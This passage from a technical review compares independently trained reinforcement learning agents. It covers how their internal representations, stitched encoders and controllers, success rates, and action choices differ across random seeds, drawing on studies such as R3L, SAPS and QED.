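Almost any solution to the game depends on the directions in which boxes move, so representing them is useful to every agent. The architecture makes one representation especially convenient, because a push moves a box by one square and a three-by-three kernel can pass activity to a neighbouring square. The network applies the same kernel everywhere, so it needs to learn the effect of a push to the right only once. Both ResNets also use such kernels, so results from them can't show whether the same channels would appear in a network without these kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that transformers or recurrent networks without a grid structure might learn a different algorithm.

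It is unclear whether the grid modules simply reflect the separate horizontal and vertical inputs. The Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues receives an image rather than separate coordinates, yet it develops separate channels for up, down, left and right. Direction-specific parts can therefore form without direction-specific input features, although the separate actions and the shape of the kernels may still encourage them.

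The task alone doesn't determine how specialised a network's parts become. In the supervised networks described earlier, which are not reinforcement learning policies, specialisation changed while the tasks stayed the same. Saha and colleagues altered the specialisation of neurons by changing the activation function, and Shi and colleagues strengthened specialisation in their arithmetic networks by penalising weights.

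In the main Sokoban network, functions correspond unusually closely to individual channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as probes that combined all the channels, and better than features from sparse autoencoders. One possible reason is that the DRC's gates multiply each channel's values separately. Mixing the channels by a rotation would therefore change what the layer computes, which may favour storing a direction in its own channel. Training the same agent over several seeds with a different kind of gate would test this explanation.

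## How much independently trained agents still differ

The five Sokoban networks contain the same kinds of channels, but one network may not be able to use another's activations. Researchers can test this by stitching the first part of one trained network to the last part of another and measuring the combined agent's return. The combined agent can succeed only if the first part supplies the information the last part needs in a form it can use.

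### Joining agents with different seeds

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) stitched agents that had learned from images with PPO. Their main task was CarRacing, in which the agent sees a car from above and steers it around a randomly generated track. They cut each network after its convolutional layers, splitting it into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses among five actions such as steering left and braking.

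The researchers combined encoders and controllers across seeds, grass colours, camera distances and driving tasks. Four agents that differ only in seed allow twelve ways to join one agent's encoder to another's controller. On green grass, intact agents scored 829 on average, while these combinations scored 175. The standard deviation of 304 suggests that a few happened to be partly compatible.

To make the parts compatible, R3L describes each observation by its similarity to a shared list of other observations, called anchors:

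$$z(o)=\big[\cos(\phi(o),\phi(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(\phi(o),\phi(a_d))\big]$$

Here $\phi(o)$ is the encoder's activation vector for the observation $o$, and $a_1,\dots,a_d$ are the anchors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an encoder gives activations of $(1,1)$ for an observation and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for two anchors. The observation's cosine similarity to each anchor is 0.71. A second encoder that rotates all these activations by 90 degrees gives the same similarities. A third that triples the first coordinate changes them to 0.95 and 0.32. R3L therefore removes differences caused by rotation or overall scaling, but not those caused by uneven stretching.

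The controllers have to train on these similarities from the start, because a controller trained on ordinary activations can't use them. The anchors' activations shift as the encoder changes during training, so R3L smooths them with a moving average. The printed formula gives the newest values 99.9% of the weight, which would smooth very little, so its two weights are probably swapped.

The table compares intact agents with combinations of different seeds. The Atari results are for a plain background.

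| Task | Standard agents | Standard agents, joined | R3L agents | R3L agents, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, green grass | 829 | 175 | 832 | 781 |
| CarRacing, red grass | 854 | 43 | 797 | 776 |
| CarRacing, blue grass | 852 | 11 | 811 | 792 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 0 |
| Boxing | 95 | −29 | 95 | 65 |
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 146 | 71 |

In CarRacing, joining R3L agents lowered the score by only 2% to 6%. The Atari results were much weaker, and in Breakout even the intact R3L agents scored half as much as standard agents.

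Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the joined agents averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 20. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 21, so most results must have been close to a complete win or a complete loss, and the average doesn't describe a typical combination. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games require more precise actions than CarRacing, where a driver can correct a small mistake a moment later.

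### A transformation between finished agents

R3L changes how the agents train, so it can't establish how similar ordinary agents are. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, avoided this problem with a method called SAPS. It takes two finished agents, records both encoders' activations for the same anchors, and fits an affine transformation from one to the other:

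$$\tau(x)=Rx+b$$

The matrix $R$ and the constants $b$ convert the first encoder's activations $x$ into approximately those that the second agent's encoder would produce. Neither the encoder nor the controller is trained further.

The researchers tested SAPS with five seeds on CarRacing and on LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. The table again covers combinations that differ only in seed. The last column gives the share of the lost score that the transformation recovered. For CarRacing this share is approximate, because the scores of the intact agents come from the R3L study.

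| Task | Intact | Joined directly | Joined with SAPS | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, green grass | 829 | 175 | 822 | 99% |
| CarRacing, red grass | 854 | 43 | 807 | 94% |
| CarRacing, blue grass | 852 | 11 | 814 | 95% |
| LunarLander, white background | 221 | −413 | 19 | 68% |
| LunarLander, red background | 192 | −403 | 33 | 73% |

In CarRacing, one agent's encoder therefore fails with another's controller mostly because the two agents use different coordinates. The recovered shares for LunarLander overstate how well the method works there, since an average of 19 is still far below an intact agent's. Ricciardi and colleagues think that a slight mismatch in the activations can push the craft off course and make it crash. They could not train R3L agents on LunarLander, so the two methods can't be compared there.

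### What remains after alignment

The remaining loss could come from the anchors rather than from a difference in what the two encoders represent. There may be too few anchors to fit the transformation well, or they may cover the wrong situations. A small error can take the combined agent somewhere neither original agent usually went, where the transformation is less accurate. Any of these three causes could explain the failure in LunarLander. Refitting the transformation with more anchors, including some from the combined agent's own episodes, would help distinguish them.

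A close match on the anchors is weak evidence by itself that the two encoders are similar. With $d$ activations, an affine transformation can match $d+1$ typical anchors exactly, even if the encoders are unrelated. The combined agent's return is a better test, because the agent receives many images that were not anchors.

Ricciardi and colleagues also compared activations for matching images from two versions of each task. Alignment raised the average cosine similarity from between 0.23 and 0.30 to between 0.92 and 0.99. Even at 0.92, a sizeable difference remains, because the two activation vectors are 23 degrees apart and the component of one perpendicular to the other is 39% as long as the whole vector. At 0.99, it is 14% as long.

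High cosine similarity can also come from the average activation alone. Suppose each image's activation vector is the average vector, with length 10, plus a deviation of length 2 that depends on the image. Two images with unrelated deviations still have a cosine similarity of $100/104\approx0.96$. An affine transformation can match the averages through the constants $b$ without matching anything about individual images. Subtracting the averages first, as CKA does, or reporting the similarity of mismatched images as a baseline could rule this out. This matters for the LunarLander agents because their aligned activations were highly similar, but the combined agents could not land reliably.

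### Why stitching can't find modules

The transformation can mix all the neurons in a layer, so two agents can exchange encoders without having the same modules. Agents A and C from the earlier comparison of three invented agents demonstrate this. A has one hidden neuron for each axis, with activations $d_x$ and $d_y$, while each of C's three neurons responds to both distances. An affine transformation can still recover A's activations from C's:

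$$d_x=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2-h_3),\qquad d_y=\tfrac12(h_1-h_2+h_3)$$

C's encoder therefore works perfectly with A's controller. A's encoder also works with C's controller. No affine transformation can reproduce $h_2$ and $h_3$ exactly from the two distances, but C's controller uses only $h_1 = d_x+d_y$ and $h_2-h_3 = d_x-d_y$. Stitching succeeds in both directions, although A has a separate module for each axis and C has none.

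Successful stitching is evidence that concepts recur, in the sense used for the Sokoban agents. A researcher could test for recurring modules by restricting the transformation so that each module's activations can affect only the paired module in the other agent. If the restricted transformation preserved the return as well as the full one does, the agents' division into modules would match too. The restriction would make stitching fail between A and C.

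Stitching also doesn't show whether the agents behave alike. Agent A's encoder works with agent B's controller without any transformation, even though the two agents take different routes.

### The spread in success

Early comparisons of trained agents looked mainly at scores. In *Let's Play Again*, researchers trained agents from ten seeds with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, and had every agent play 100 games. For one algorithm in Q\*bert, individual agents' scores formed two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 lay between them, where few scores fell. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled scores across seeds. A wide spread of scores can thus come from variation within each agent, differences between agents, or both.

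Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, removed the variation within agents. The agent had 16 steps to reach a given square of an empty eight-by-eight grid and earned a reward only on arrival. A network estimated the value of each square for a given goal, and the trained agent always moved to the neighbouring square with the highest value. The moves and the environment were deterministic, so Dash could test all 4,032 combinations of start and goal and report success rates with no sampling error.

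Over 20 seeds, the average success rate was 0.44, but individual agents ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. Dash describes their training statistics as similar. For example, seed 16 succeeded in 39% of its training episodes and seed 11 in 41%, yet seed 16 was the best agent in the final test and seed 11 was one of the two worst. Across all 20 seeds, however, training success has a correlation of about 0.5 with final success, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in final success.

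When Dash sampled training goals at the edge of the grid more often, the agents did not become more alike, and their success ranged from 0.15 to 0.70.

These agents trained for only 500 episodes, with one round of updates after each, whereas the agents of Soligo and colleagues went through about 250,000 updates. Much of the spread may reflect unfinished learning, so we should not expect the same spread among agents that have mastered their task.

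Two agents can also have equal success rates but succeed on different combinations. Seeds 6 and 7 each succeeded on 53% of the combinations, so at least 6% of all combinations must be successes for both, but the seeds could differ on most of the rest. If their successes were independent, about 28% would be successes for both.

Dash's analysis can show where two such agents differ. For each goal, it draws an arrow from every square to the square the agent enters next. Every path then ends either at the goal or in a loop that never reaches it. In one agent, all paths led to the goal at (3,4), but most paths for the goal at (4,3), only two steps away, ended in a loop. If an agent would step onto the goal from at most half of the adjacent squares, it usually fails to reach that goal from most starting squares too. This rule identified goals with a success rate below 25% with a precision of 92%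 and a recall of 93%.

Overlaying the arrows from two seeds would show the squares where the agents choose different moves. It would also distinguish harmless differences, such as two equally short routes, from those that trap one agent in a loop.

### Different actions in the same situation

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured disagreement between policies directly. Their score compares the action probabilities of two runs in the same situation and averages over situations and pairs of runs:

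$$\mathcal{V}=\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi^{(j)}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The situations $s$ are ones that the trained policies visit. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

One study trained agents from ten random seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run. With two standard algorithms, the agents earned high returns but diverged greatly between runs. In the cheetah task, one agent began with a small hop, another walked, and a third hopped and then made a larger jump.

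Such differences can start from small discrepancies in estimated value. Suppose one run estimates a value of 1.0 for "right" and 0.8 for "up", and another estimates the reverse. In this kind of algorithm, an action's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is its estimated value and $\alpha$ is the temperature, which controls how random the policy is.

| Temperature | "Right" in run 1 | "Right" in run 2 | KL divergence |
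|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.02 |

At a low temperature, a difference of 0.2 in the estimates makes the two agents choose opposite actions almost every time. Hussing and colleagues proved that the divergence between two policies in a situation is at most twice the largest disagreement in value divided by the temperature. A higher temperature therefore guarantees more similar policies, but a very high one makes every policy almost random.

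Q-value expectile disagreement (QED) raises the temperature only where value estimates are uncertain. One run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED uses the disagreement between two critics within the same run. The temperature falls as the critics come to agree. This substitute is imperfect because both critics learn from the same data, so they could agree with each other but not with the critics of another run.

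QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a suitable setting it did not lower the return. The strongest settings brought the divergence close to 1 but lowered the return by about 5% with one algorithm and more than 10% with the other. The agents also learned more slowly. In tasks with many action dimensions, the divergence often stayed above 1.

Some of this reduction could reflect more random actions, but two other results suggest that the agents did become more alike. The distance between different agents' actions fell, whereas randomness alone would tend to increase it. In the cheetah task, all the QED agents began with the same wide jump.

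More similar behaviour did not always make returns more consistent. QED cut the variation in return by up to 50% with an algorithm designed to keep value estimates stable, but not with the other algorithm, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn.

The experiments did not examine the agents' internal parts, so it is unknown whether agents that jump in the same way also share modules.

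### Shared rules and different actions

Descriptions of two agents' behavior can look similar even when the agents act differently. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents with different seeds on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Liu divided each of the agent's four measurements into four ranges, giving 256 cells. If an agent entered a cell often enough during training and chose one action there at least 70% of the time, that cell and action became a rule.

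On average, two agents had 56% of their combined rules in common. The agents from seeds 11 and 29 had 58% in common, and their rules gave the same action in all 77 cells for which both had a rule. Liu then tested these two agents on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's episodes. They chose the same action in only 51.4% of the states, about the rate expected by chance with two actions.

The rules allow this much disagreement because each one summarises many states. Suppose two agents enter exactly the same states in a cell and each pushes right in 70% of them. They could still disagree in up to 60% of those states if they never depart from the rule in the same state. Liu names the coarse cells as a possible explanation.

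It may also matter that the rules come from actions the agents sampled throughout training, while the test used each finished agent's most probable action. This mismatch had a large effect in Acrobot, another of Liu's tasks, where a policy that combined the rules of all eight agents scored −443 with rules from sampled actions and −142 with rules from the most probable actions.

The choice of agents also limits the result. Seed 11 kept the pole up for the maximum of 500 steps, but seed 29 was the worst of the eight, averaging 131, so their disagreement doesn't show how often two successful agents disagree. Four of the agents reached 500 steps, and comparing the six pairs among them would be more informative.

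In states from the seed 29 agent's episodes, the seed 11 agent chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000. In states from the seed 11 agent's episodes, the seed 29 agent chose the other action every time. Each agent used both actions about equally in its own states. The two agents seem to balance the pole in different regions, and each almost always pushes in one direction when outside its own region.

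### How behaviour can shape representations

These results suggest a link between what an agent does and what its network represents, because an agent learns mostly from the situations it visits. Agents A and B again provide a simple case. On the way to a target two squares right and two up, they observe these distances $(d_x,d_y)$ before their four moves:

- A: (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,1)
- B: (2,2), (2,1), (2,0), (1,0)

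In A's experience, the horizontal distance has a variance of 0.69 and the vertical distance 0.19, while in B's experience the figures are reversed. If each agent's activations are recorded from its own episodes, the two networks look different even though their hidden neurons are identical. This is another reason to compare agents on a shared list of observations.

Training on such different experience could also produce real differences. If an agent rarely meets two features together, one neuron can respond to both without reducing the agent's return much. Which features rarely appear together depends on the routes the agent takes, so two agents with different early habits could end up with different features sharing neurons. A researcher could test this by starting several networks with the same hidden weights but with output biases that favour different first moves, then comparing the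 trained networks' responses to the same list of observations.

The stitching results give some indirect evidence. Ricciardi and colleagues joined encoders from ordinary driving agents to controllers from agents trained on two altered tasks. One task reordered the same five actions, which changes the outputs but not the driving. The other required the agent to drive slowly.

| Encoder | Reordered actions (intact: 879) | Slow driving (intact: 996) |
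|---|---|---|
| Green grass | 846 | 764 |
| Red grass | 838 | 824 |
| Blue grass | 832 | 746 |

The loss was 4% to 5% for reordered actions but 17% to 25% for slow driving, so encoders transferred less well between agents that drove differently. However, the larger loss may only reflect a stricter penalty for errors in the slow task, where an agent loses 100 points for driving too fast. Scores on the slow task also varied widely between combinations, with standard deviations of 192 to 319.

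### The level of description

How much two agents differ depends on which properties one compares. Some of the clearest examples come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks on tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the networks' activations varied considerably, especially between architectures, but their fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same unless the input changes them, were often arranged in the same way.

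For instance, a network that remembers whether the last signal was positive or negative needs two stable patterns and a way to move between them. The patterns can lie anywhere in activation space and any distance apart. Two such networks may therefore look very different on a measure that compares distances, even though lists of their fixed points and transitions would be identical.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi and colleagues, studies which kinds of agreement between networks training reliably produces. A kind of agreement is reliable if two independent runs have it with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%. One of the paper's theoretical cases is a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. If the first half multiplies the input by an invertible matrix $M$, the second half can multiply by $M^{-1}$ and recover the input perfectly. Every such $M$ works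 equally well, so the distances between activations depend on which $M$ the training procedure selects, not on the task alone. Tests on this model confirmed the main predictions, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions.

The grid agents have the same kind of freedom. Their last hidden layer has 32 neurons, but the four action probabilities depend only on the differences between four scores, which three directions in activation space determine. Activity in the other 29 directions can change without affecting the agent's actions, so training for return does not push that activity to match across seeds.

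By this argument, training one network on more tasks should make different seeds agree more if the tasks need different information. If the same layer also had to supply scores for four unrelated actions in a second task, the number of free directions would fall from 29 to 26. If both tasks needed only the distances $d_x$ and $d_y$, the second might add no new constraint. Any increase in agreement would be in directions in activation space rather than in groups of neurons.
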